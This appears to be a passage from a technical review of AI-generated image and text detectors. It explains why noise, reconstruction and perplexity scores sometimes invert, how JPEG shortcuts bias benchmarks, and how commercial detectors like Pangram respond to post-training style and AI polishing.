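At σ = 0.05, the test is excellent on BigGAN but inverted on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on Wukong, a related model. With only 100 images per generator, the standard error for the two inverted results is about 0.03, so Stable Diffusion is clearly below 0.5, while Wukong is borderline and could be due to chance. At σ = 0.3, both are clearly below 0.5, and six of the seven generators are inverted. At σ = 0.01, every generator is above 0.5, though Stable Diffusion only barely.

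The AUROC also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. Zhou and Wang normally used DINOv2's last layer. When they used the sixth layer instead, still at σ = 0.05, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.48 for VQDM and rose from 0.41 to 0.52 for Stable Diffusion.

### Ruling out a mistake

A sign error can't explain the reversal, because it would have affected every generator and only some reversed. The reversal also appears in the raw similarities used to compute the AUROC. At σ = 0.05, the average similarity is 0.947 for photographs, 0.811 for BigGAN's images and 0.957 for Stable Diffusion's, so Stable Diffusion's images move less than photographs. The gap is larger at σ = 0.3, where photographs average 0.389 and Stable Diffusion's images 0.650. At σ = 0.01, photographs have the higher similarity, as expected, but only by 0.9952 to 0.9948.

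Zhou and Wang compared these averages with the AUROC for every generator at three noise levels. In all 21 cases, the AUROC was below 0.5 exactly when the generator's average similarity was higher than the photographs'. Scores from a second run, which used separate code and fresh noise, had a correlation of 0.989 with those from the first.

### Are the images too clean?

Zhou and Wang tentatively suggest that images from Stable Diffusion and Wukong are locally smoother than photographs. Both models finish by decoding a compressed representation into pixels, which may leave out the fine grain that a camera sensor produces. If so, the images would become more stable than photographs once the added noise is stronger than natural sensor noise, and the detector would be mistaking the cleaner images for human work. Zhou and Wang say that their measurements are consistent with this explanation but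 don't prove it, and they didn't measure smoothness.

Other papers disagree on whether such images are smooth. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) describes a "squeaky-clean" or "airbrushed" look in the output of diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion, and attributes this to poorly modelled fine detail. But *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites an earlier finding that diffusion models often produce too much high-frequency content, which is the opposite of smoothness.

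The best evidence that smoothness isn't the full explanation comes from Tsai and colleagues, who did measure fine detail. They blurred each image slightly and added up how much the pixels changed. When they used this total as a detector, with more detail counting as fake, its AUROC was 0.22 for both ADM and VQDM. Images from these two generators therefore have less fine detail than photographs in about 78% of pairs. Yet the noise test detects both, with an AUROC above 0.8 at σ = 0.05. Smooth images can evidently move either more or less than photographs under noise, so something else about Stable Diffusion's output must contribute. Neither group ran the more direct test of smoothing the photographs slightly, or adding camera-like grain to the generated images, to see whether the scores change as predicted.

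Smoothness is also a poor proxy for quality. A slightly blurred photograph is smoother than a sharp one, but few people would call it better.

### Newer generators

All seven generators in the audit are old. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (Sonoda and Srinivasan, 2026) tested RIGID on OpenFake, which has images from 34 generators and variants, most of them newer than those in the audit. RIGID's AUROC averaged 0.54 and was below 0.5 for 14 of the 34, including Imagen 4 (0.47) and Recraft v2 (0.32). It was 0.51 for GPT-image-1.

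So the reversal isn't limited to Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it doesn't get steadily worse as generators improve. OpenFake includes two versions each of Midjourney, Recraft, Ideogram and Imagen, and RIGID did better on the newer version of all four. Its AUROC rose from 0.44 on Midjourney 6 to 0.64 on Midjourney 7.

The same paper shows an even stronger reversal in AEROBLADE, which treats a low reconstruction error as a sign of a generated image. Its scores were inverted on 27 of the 34 generators. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, its AUROC was 0.83 on GenImage, 0.72 on a third dataset and 0.27 on OpenFake. The generator is nominally the same in all three, so the difference must come from the photographs, the prompts or the processing.

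Tsai and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.02 for AEROBLADE on faces from a generator called CollabDiff. In nearly every pair, the generated face contains more fine detail than the genuine one. Fine detail is hard to reconstruct, which is probably why AEROBLADE scores the generated faces as genuine. Qi and colleagues, as described earlier, expect the AUROC of such a detector to fall to 0.5 and no further, but their argument compares images that are equally hard to reconstruct, and real test sets don't guarantee that.

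Whether a generated image's embedding moves more or less than a photograph's depends on how the detector alters the image. Two recent detectors take their embeddings from the thirteenth layer of the same version of CLIP but make opposite assumptions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, blur the image and assume that the embeddings of generated images move more. Sonoda and Srinivasan add only fine-grained noise and assume that they move less. Both detectors do well on GenImage, with average AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.97.

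Sonoda and Srinivasan's detector also averages 0.88 on OpenFake, and its lowest result is 0.70. RIGID's failure on these images therefore doesn't mean they are indistinguishable from photographs.

### Why reversing the score doesn't help

Flipping the sign of an inverted detector's score improves detection for some generators but can ruin it for others. At σ = 0.05, flipping the noise test would raise its AUROC for Stable Diffusion from 0.41 to about 0.6 but lower its AUROC for BigGAN from 0.93 to 0.07. To flip the sign only for the generators that need it, a user would have to know which generator made the image, and would therefore already know that the image was AI-generated.

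Lowering the noise to 0.01 is better because no generator's scores then reverse. Stable Diffusion still scores 0.53, which with 100 images is indistinguishable from guessing.

Another idea is to flag unusual scores in either direction. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, tried this with a detector called ZED. ZED uses a lossless image compressor trained only on photographs, which predicts each pixel from its surroundings. The score is

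D = actual coding cost − expected coding cost.

Generated images should take more bits to encode than the compressor predicts, which gives a large D. Images from GLIDE took fewer bits than predicted, so the AUROC on one test set was 0.23. Taking the absolute value of D raised the AUROC for GLIDE to 0.89 but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.25 for DDPM and from 0.74 to 0.41 for Adobe Firefly.

Taking the absolute value of the score assumes that photographs normally score near zero. If the photographs in a test set score well below zero, generated images that score a little higher are closer to zero and look more genuine than the photographs. This probably explains the losses, although the published AUROCs don't show where each group's scores lie. Averaged over 30 test sets, the absolute value did slightly better than the plain score (0.86 against 0.83), but it moves the inversion to other generators.

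Averaging several detectors fails for a similar reason. In Zhou and Wang's audit, the noise test worked well on ADM, BigGAN and VQDM, while a reconstruction score like AEROBLADE's worked well on GLIDE and Midjourney. Averaging scores did not beat the best single one, which had an AUROC of 0.835. An equal-weight average of all four scores reached 0.782, and an average of the best reconstruction score and the noise test reached 0.829. For Stable Diffusion and Wukong, the average includes a score that is reversed.

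Tsai and colleagues propose a more careful combination called MINDER, which measures how far an image moves under noise and under blur and keeps the smaller of the two. They expect a photograph to be stable under at least one of them. In their tests, MINDER balanced performance on faces and general images better than either measure alone. But Sonoda and Srinivasan found that its average AUROC on OpenFake was 0.536, the same as RIGID's.

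A learned combination can do better if developers fit it to the right data. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined five scores from three trained detectors. On a set of 2,000 faces, a combination fitted on other images did slightly worse than the best single score (0.990 against 0.996). Refitting it on labelled faces from the same set raised the figure to 0.999. The original combination had an AUROC of 0.41 on 80 screenshots, but with so few images the 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 0.55, so they rightly don't call this an inversion.

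### JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph

File formats can also reverse a detector. JPEG compression discards some information and leaves faint damage, while PNG keeps every pixel intact. In GenImage and many similar datasets, the photographs are JPEGs and the generated images are PNGs, so a detector trained on them can learn that compression damage means "real". This is an unintended version of the shortcuts that researchers planted in speech data.

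In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues showed that detectors learn to associate JPEG compression with real images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on GenImage and then compressed the generated test images. Even light compression made many of them pass as real, and a detector trained on BigGAN's images accepted all of them. Compression might have erased the traces of generation, so they also tested photographs of faces, which have no such traces, before and after compressing them. A detector trained on Midjourney's images recognised 80% of the uncompressed photographs as real, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. This detector was therefore more likely to reject a genuine photograph when the file's technical quality was higher.

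The shortcut also makes test results depend heavily on which photographs are used. Cozzolino and colleagues tested DIRE, another reconstruction-based detector, on images from DALL-E 3. Its AUROC was 0.999 against compressed photographs and 0.476 against uncompressed ones. The AUROC of a detector that looks for differences in noise patterns fell from 0.995 to 0.002. Losing the compression cue can explain a fall to chance (0.5), but a fall to 0.002 requires some other difference that makes the detector rate photographs as more likely to be generated than the DALL-E 3 images. The two tests also used different DALL-E 3 images, so the compression of the photographs wasn't the only difference between them.

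The usual correction is to give real and generated images the same compression. Grommelt and colleagues selected photographs saved at JPEG quality 96 and compressed the generated images to match. Detectors retrained on this data were 67% accurate on lightly compressed test images, up from 54%. When the researchers also matched image sizes, which had been a second shortcut, average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83%. They had expected detectors to generalise less well without the compression shortcut, since every part of GenImage contains it. To explain why this didn't happen, they suggest that detectors may have to learn real traces of generation once the shortcut is removed. Alternatively, the original detectors may have learned to tell real compression damage from diffusion models' imitation of it, which may carry over poorly to other generators.

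Later researchers have adopted similar corrections. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, compress GenImage's generated images to quality 96 before testing. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) does much the same, and also tests on a dataset that stores both real and generated images without compression. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trains detectors on a corrected version of GenImage, using only fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detectors built on the strongest vision models generalise well to diffusion models that were not used in training.

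The problem is still easy to miss. Singh and colleagues discovered it only after a reviewer's question. In a sample of 500 of their face images, the genuine ones all used one set of JPEG compression settings and the generated ones all used another, so a program could have separated them by those settings alone.

Compression doesn't explain the reversal of the noise test. Zhou and Wang re-encoded every image at JPEG quality 95 and repeated their measurements at σ = 0.05. The AUROC fell from 0.408 to 0.400 for Stable Diffusion and from 0.445 to 0.436 for Wukong. The correction is imperfect because the photographs have now been JPEG-compressed twice and the generated images once, a difference that Grommelt and colleagues warn can itself act as a cue. But if the original difference in compression had caused the inversion, re-encoding should have moved these figures noticeably towards 0.5.

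One version of the reconstruction score seemed to improve as Zhou and Wang compressed the original files more heavily, with its AUROC rising from 0.740 to 0.762. After re-encoding, the rise was half as large, and nearly all of it came from BigGAN, whose small, enlarged images became easier to detect when compressed.

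## Perplexity as a sign of machine text

Like the training-free image scores, perplexity can be used for detection only if researchers choose whether high or low scores indicate machine text. That choice has reversed since 2008, when researchers flagged text that was improbable under a language model. Today's perplexity-based detectors flag probable text.

### What the number means

A language model goes through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a text of T tokens, the perplexity is

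PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This equals one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.1.

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) measured perplexity on HC3, a collection of questions that both people and ChatGPT answered. Under GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the median was 44.31 for the human answers and 11.35 for ChatGPT's. The typical token probability was therefore about 0.023 in human answers and 0.088 in ChatGPT's, nearly four times as high. The larger GPT-2 XL gave lower medians, 26.42 and 6.38, but a similar ratio. A perplexity value therefore means little unless the reference model is named, and each reference model needs its own threshold.

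### When improbable wording gave the machine away

In 2008, spammers filled web pages with generated text to attract search engines. One page contained the phrase "the burgundian premeditation in the Vinogradoff". In *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring*, Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon tried to detect such text. Their baseline detector flagged texts with high perplexity under n-gram models, which predict each word from the two or three words before it. It made no errors on pages from a real spam network.

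The detector failed when the spam came from a better language model. Lavergne and colleagues generated fake texts with n-gram models of different orders and reported F-measures, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of fakes caught. With a 4-gram detector trained on Wikipedia and texts of 2,000 words, the F-measure was 0.97 for fakes from a 2-gram generator but only 0.29 for fakes from a 3-gram generator. An F-measure can't show whether the detector had only become worse at separating fakes from real text or had begun to rank fakes as more authentic than real text.

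Their second method looked for missing stock phrases. In English, "breakfast" nearly always follows "bed and", so the method counted "bed and the" as strong evidence of forgery. This raised the F-measure for the 3-gram fakes to 0.87. Using the expected phrase made a text look human under this method, whereas a modern perplexity detector counts the same phrase as slight evidence of a machine.

Early detectors of machine translation relied on similar cues. *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation* (2019) describes several that used n-gram models to estimate fluency, and others that looked for the low coherence of translated text. But one detector for social media messages already counted some bad writing as human, treating misspellings as a sign of a person and untranslated words as a sign of a machine.

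### Why the direction changed

A standard identity explains how both rules can be right. If a source writes with word probabilities Q and the reference model predicts with probabilities p, then on average, per token,

log-perplexity = H(Q) + KL(Q‖p).

The first term, the entropy, is large when the source varies its word choices widely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the reference model predicts the source badly. The spam generators of 2008 had a large second term because they produced word sequences that nobody writes. Modern generators have a small one because they learned from similar text to the reference model. Their entropy is usually low too, because developers and users set them to prefer likely words.

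Baidya and colleagues' second dataset shows how much perplexity depends on the sampling settings. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer 15,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5) at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. At that temperature, a word that was six times as likely as another becomes about 13 times as likely. The top-p setting then discards the least likely words, which together account for up to a tenth of the probability. Both settings lower perplexity regardless of the answer's quality.

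The direction of the signal has therefore reversed, but only the older rule tested quality. In 2008 high perplexity usually meant nonsense, while low perplexity now means conventional wording, which may be clear or dull. A good poem and a random list of words can both have high perplexity. Checking paraphrases for low perplexity, as Sadasivan and colleagues do, can catch garbled text but doesn't show that predictable prose is better than what people write.

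### The "polarity inversion"

Baidya and colleagues call their result a "critical polarity inversion". They scored answers from both datasets with five reference models. In all ten combinations, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.93 when they counted low perplexity as machine-like, and it would have been between 0.07 and 0.11 under the opposite assumption.

The measurements are sound, but calling the result an inversion is misleading. It is inverted only relative to the 2008 rule from Lavergne and colleagues, whom Baidya and colleagues cite when they introduce perplexity thresholds. Researchers had already reported in 2019 that people draw on a wider range of a language model's possible next words than generators do, and text detectors have treated a wider range as a sign of human writing ever since. The score also reversed for every generator, whereas the image noise test reversed for only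 some, so a single change of sign corrected every case.

The generators are also old. Baidya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT) and Mistral-7B, so their results can't show how perplexity behaves on better writing. The human answers are another problem, because about 69% of the HC3 questions and all of the ELI5 ones come from Reddit, where people write casually and make typos. Part of the perplexity gap may therefore come from the difference between informal and formal prose.

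The same benchmark does contain an unintended inversion. Baidya and colleagues asked language models whether a person or a machine had written each text. Without labelled examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.67 on HC3 and 0.73 on ELI5. With them, its AUROC fell to 0.32 and 0.43. The standard error is about 0.04 with 200 texts per dataset, so the HC3 result is a clear inversion, but the ELI5 result could be chance. The examples lowered the AUROC on HC3 for all five models in the comparison, including GPT-4o-mini (from 0.85 to 0.72). ChatGPT generated the machine texts in both conditions, so the quality of its writing can't explain the drop.

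The wording of the question can matter as much. Llama-2-13B at first had AUROCs as low as 0.36, which Baidya and colleagues attribute to its tendency to answer "no" to everything. They reversed the question, asking whether a human wrote the text, and subtracted the model's average bias from its answers. Its AUROC then reached 0.81 without examples. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking that AUROC measures, so the new wording or some other change to the procedure must have produced the improvement.

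### Binoculars on newer models

Plain perplexity has an obvious weakness, which is that some subjects are harder to predict than others. Binoculars, a training-free detector, tries to correct for this with two related language models, by default Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Its score is

B = log-perplexity under model 1 / log cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2.

Binoculars divides a passage's log-perplexity by its log cross-perplexity, which measures how much two models' predictions disagree at each position, regardless of which token came next. It treats a low ratio as a sign of machine text. For example, a passage with a log-perplexity of 3.0 and a log cross-perplexity of 3.75 scores 0.8. A passage where both values are 2.0 scores 1.0, so Binoculars rates it as more human even though its perplexity is lower.

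In the thesis *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) tested Binoculars on scientific writing, BBC news and stories from Reddit, with machine versions from several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the detection rate at the threshold that flags 1% of human texts.

| Kind of text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
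|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 0.99 / 62% | 0.88 / 0% | 0.93 / 0% | 0.80 / 0% |
| News | 0.99 / 41% | 0.97 / 1% | 0.85 / 9% | 0.95 / 11% |
| Creative | 0.99 / 99% | 0.98 / 40% | 0.91 / 27% | 0.97 / 30% |

Binoculars gets worse on the newer models, but its overall ranking stays well above chance, with a lowest AUROC of 0.80. On academic text, however, the strict threshold flags 1% of the human texts and almost none of the machine ones, so with equal numbers of each, more of the flagged texts would be human. The ranking is inverted at the extreme end of the scale, though it is correct over most of the rest.

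This is surprising for a detector with an AUROC of 0.93. If human and machine scores were both normal with equal spread, such a detector would catch about 40% of machine texts at 1% false alarms. A rate near zero means that a small group of human texts looks more machine-like than practically everything GPT-4.1 wrote. David had at most about 330 human examples per domain for the GPT-4.1 comparison, so the 1% threshold depends on only about three texts. The GPT-4o comparison had about 2,000 human examples and gave the same 0%.

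At the same false-alarm rate, David reports that detection of Anthropic's models on academic text falls from 49% for Claude 3 Opus to 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On stories, it falls from 94% to 80% and then 62%, but rises to 81% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which doesn't look like a steady decline. David suggests that newer models write text that is statistically closer to human writing, and that GPT-3.5 was easy to detect partly because it resembles the Falcon models. Both explanations are plausible, but the thesis doesn't measure writing quality. The newest models it tests date from April and May 2025.

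The same gap between AUROC and detection at low false-alarm rates appears in other benchmarks. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) describes a detector that had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught fewer than 20% of machine texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) reports that statistical detectors fall to near chance when a language model rewrites or polishes a human text instead of writing its own. An average AUROC near 0.5 may hide generators for which the score is reversed.

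The newer texts still differ from human ones. David also trained classifiers on the output of individual generators, and each detected at least 95% of its generator's texts with a 1% false alarm rate, even for the newest models. But a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's output detected only 22% of o4-mini's texts.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) found a similar divide using only perplexity. Hao computed the GPT-2 perplexity of each essay and of its sentences, and trained a separate classifier on these numbers for each of seven OpenAI models. Classifiers trained on models from GPT-4 to o3-mini worked well on essays from other models in that group but poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. Classifiers trained on o4-mini or GPT-5 worked on essays from either model but did poorly on the other five. The perplexity of the two groups must therefore differ from that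 of human essays in different ways, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that low perplexity indicates machine text. A classifier trained on all seven models detected each of them well, although the essays answered only two prompts from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

### People who write predictably

A perplexity detector wrongly flags people whose wording is easy to predict. They may be writing in a genre with fixed formulas, such as a scientific abstract or a legal notice, or they may prefer common words. Public texts carry an additional risk, because a text in the reference model's training data will have unusually low perplexity. Either effect could explain the human academic texts that Binoculars ranked as more machine-like than GPT-4o's, but David didn't examine what those texts had in common.

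The greatest concern has been for second-language writers, since they often have a smaller vocabulary and rely on phrases learned as a unit. Hao describes two conflicting findings. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023, from a small dataset, that many public detectors falsely flagged essays by non-native English writers more often than essays by native ones. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues used a much larger collection of test essays and found that carefully developed detectors need not have this bias. Hao co-authored the second study and works at ETS, which runs the GRE and has an interest in usable detectors.

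The two results are compatible. A general-purpose detector with a single threshold will flag more people from any group that writes more predictably. Developers who have thousands of genuine essays from the same test, including many by second-language writers, can train a classifier to allow for the difference and check its false alarms in each group. Most teachers and employers don't have such a collection. Hao warns that error rates may still differ between groups and advises against relying on a detector's output alone.

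Newer generators make this harder to avoid. Relaxing Binoculars' threshold catches more of their output but also flags more people, beginning with the most predictable writers. On academic text from o4-mini, David reports an accuracy of 73% with equal numbers of human and machine texts. The false-alarm rate and the share of machine texts missed therefore add up to 54% at that threshold, so a detector that caught three quarters of o4-mini's texts would also flag about 29% of the human ones.

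## Commercial text detectors and polished writing

The best commercial text detectors are the strongest counterexample to the idea that detectors invert as generators improve. Pangram and GPTZero, two prominent ones, catch nearly everything recent models write in response to ordinary requests and rarely flag human writing. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Pangram is a neural classifier that doesn't use perplexity, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies across a text.

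### Tests on recent models

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, used 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. Half were novel excerpts, and the rest were news, blogs, résumés and reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) checked both detectors on 400 texts before using Pangram to study the sources that AI search engines cite. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on older work by 99 well-known authors and on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest test, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), combined 24 public collections.

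| Test | Human texts flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) | Machine texts missed (Pangram / GPTZero) |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range across genres | 0–0.8% / 0–2.4% | 0–2% / 0–7% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 0 of 200 / 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 / 0 of 200 |
| Epoch AI, ordinary prompts | 0 of 495 / 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 / 2 of 297 |
| Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 / – | 3% / – |

The Chicago figures are a best case because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that best separated the passages they were testing. Pangram's thresholds ranged from about 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. Such a threshold can't show an inversion, because a detector can always match chance by flagging everything. But Pangram's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was at or very near 1. An older open-source classifier, trained on GPT-2's output, did far worse and flagged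 between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

A perfect score on 200 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested the detectors on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-written material. Each detector classified about 30% of the articles as human. That would be a high miss rate if AI wrote all 105, as they assume, but nobody has confirmed that it did. Their counts imply that both detectors classified the same 23 articles as human, and people may well have written some of those.

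Desai and colleagues include an employee of Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram. Their collections are public, so detectors may have been trained on some of the texts. To check, they tested the detectors on 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data, including some by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The only figure for Claude Fable 5, another recent model, is Pangram Labs' own 99.64%, reported in a LessWrong post, *one pager brief on pangram labs*.

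Detectors are clearly weak on mathematical writing. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed proofs and paragraphs of prose from papers that predate ChatGPT, and had language models write replacements after reading the rest of each paper. Given text extracted from the PDFs, Pangram 4 caught 32% of the proofs and 69% of the prose written by five frontier models. With a laxer threshold that flagged 0.1% of the human passages, it caught 66% and 87%, so much of the failure came from the threshold, although the new threshold depends on only about three human passages. Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, caught almost nothing.

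The proofs do contain usable cues. A detector that Huang and colleagues trained on extracted text of this kind caught 88% of the frontier models' proofs at the same false-alarm rate. They also rejected the explanation that machine proofs are detectable because they contain more errors. A detector that looks for poor quality would need that difference.

### The style left by later training

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to continue text, most of it written by people, and then train that model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If Pangram and GPTZero detected machine authorship itself, they should flag text from both the base model and the finished chatbot.

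Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* with matched sets of three texts. The texts in each set continued the same opening, taken from a human-written scientific abstract, story, opinion piece, college essay or news article. One continuation was the original author's, one came from a base model, and one came from the instruction-tuned version of that model. The machine continuations had to be within 20% of the original's length. Anand and colleagues also removed base-model continuations that had broken down into repetition or nonsense, so that these wouldn't affect the detectors' results.

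Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Pangram was 98% accurate at distinguishing human texts from the tuned models' texts, and GPTZero was 91% accurate. If those accuracies weight both kinds of text equally, GPTZero flagged roughly 3% of the human texts, about the same share as for the base models' texts.

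The base and tuned models are closely related networks, so the detectors must mainly be responding to something that the later training adds. Anand and colleagues describe it as polished phrasing, hedging, affirming phrases and a very regular structure. The comparison is imperfect because the tuned models received an explicit request, such as to write a news article on a given subject, while the base models usually received only an opening to continue. The models were also small and open, and frontier developers don't usually release their base models for testing. On scientific abstracts both detectors were only 60% accurate, but the averages imply that this figure comes from a single model.

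In the same study, Anand and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on any detector. For each word of a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of text, nearly all from before 2023. In news articles the average run was 11.7 words for people, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for tuned models. The human figure is probably inflated, because some of the original articles may be in the collection. That problem doesn't affect the gap between base and tuned models, which appeared in all five kinds of writing. Later training therefore moves a model's wording away from what people have published, even though people rate the results highly.

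Pangram responds to wording rather than ideas. Desai and colleagues used a smaller sample of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, and Pangram classified 96% of the stories as human.

Desai and colleagues also used general language models as detectors and asked them to explain their verdicts. The newest ones were about as accurate as Pangram. The explanations cited hedged claims as signs of machine prose, openly stated morals as signs of machine ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Such explanations may not reveal what decides a verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. Relying on dates would be a shortcut, but when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than when they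 reran the test.

### Does better writing look more machine-like?

If detectors respond to a style that people reward, the most popular models might be the easiest to catch. Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) found a weak trend in that direction in *LLMTrace*. They trained two detectors to find machine-made passages inside partly human texts, and compared the results for 23 generators with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For every 100 points of rating, the detectors' F-measure was higher by 0.08 and 0.10. The rating accounted for 17% of the variation between generators with one detector and 32% with the other. Tolstykh and colleagues suggest that more polished text may have a more distinctive style, but they warn that the highest-rated generators were also the most common in the training data, which would make them easier to detect whatever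 their quality.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports the opposite pattern when general language models are the detectors. Their average accuracy was 80% on texts by Llama 3.3 70B and 73% on texts by the much newer Claude Opus 4.7. Those detectors were weak compared with Pangram, so the difference may not apply to it. Together, the two studies don't establish that a generator's quality makes its text easier or harder to detect.

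Tests on human writing give clearer evidence, because a detector that treated good writing as a sign of AI would flag accomplished writers. Pangram flagged none of Jabarian and Imas's 1,000 novel excerpts and none of Epoch AI's 495 passages by established authors. Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages in Epoch AI's test.

Formal vocabulary doesn't seem to be enough to trigger a flag either. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Abstracts are full of long and academic words, yet neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 from 2013 to 2015. Karr and colleagues do report that scores rise with the use of long words and of academic words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. But that calculation mixes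 original abstracts with rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash, so the correlations could reflect the model using such words more often. They can't show that a person who uses them gets a higher score.

A similar dispute arose over African writers. In a post titled *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, Whitcomb (2026) describes an article in the *Pan African Review* whose author argued that detectors penalise Africans for writing careful, grammatical English. If so, detectors should also flag the journal's older articles. Whitcomb reports a test by another blogger in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024. The share of articles flagged rose in 2024 and much more steeply afterwards. Pangram's training data could include old public texts like these, labelled as human, which would make all the results on older writing look better than they should.

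### Human text polished by a model

The outcome is very different when a language model does the polishing. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of the 2013–15 abstracts. Pangram, which had flagged none of the originals, flagged 64% of the revisions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. Pangram's AUROC for telling the originals from the revisions was 0.98. The prompt allowed rewriting as well as grammar corrections, so these rates don't measure how often a spelling check would cause a flag.

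Smaller edits can also have a large effect on some detectors. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) had ten language models polish 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier to different degrees. Originality.ai accepted 92% of the unaltered articles as human-written, but only 12% of those that Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished at the lightest setting, which was meant to change about 10% of the text. Almohaimeed and colleagues modelled their work on a study of English text by Saha and Feizi (2025), which tested 12 detectors and found that they struggled to tell minor polishing from major.

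Polishing a draft with AI makes these detectors more likely to flag it, but the experiments don't show whether the cause is the better writing or the model's wording, because they don't compare a model's edits with a skilled human editor's edits of the same draft. The same problem arose with restored speech and enhanced faces. The model's wording is the more likely cause, since Pangram classifies published novels and abstracts as human, and these have often been through an editor.

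Whether these flags are errors depends on what the label "AI" means. Some of the collections that Desai and colleagues used count any text that has passed through a language model as AI, including versions in which typically 2% of the words changed. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only after a certain amount of editing. The researchers didn't score Pangram on AI-edited human text because it would have been marked wrong for using a different definition. A teacher who permits help with wording needs to know who did the thinking, which a detector that responds to wording can't determine.

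### What would reverse these detectors

If the next models wrote like today's base models, Pangram would catch about 9% of their texts and GPTZero about 3%, based on figures from Anand and colleagues. Both detectors would then be close to useless on those models, because losing the style that detectors look for would move their performance towards chance. A detector would be inverted, or worse than chance, only if it flagged an even larger share of people's writing, which would require people to use that style more than the models do.

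Some evidence suggests that current models can partly lose the style that detectors recognize. In Epoch AI's second test, the models imitated particular authors instead of writing in their usual manner. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with 24% to 29% of passages missed, and fiction the easiest, with 1% to 5%. The misses include passages that a detector labelled "mixed". Even on the scientific passages, Pangram caught three quarters of the imitations and flagged none of the human originals, so it was far from inverting.

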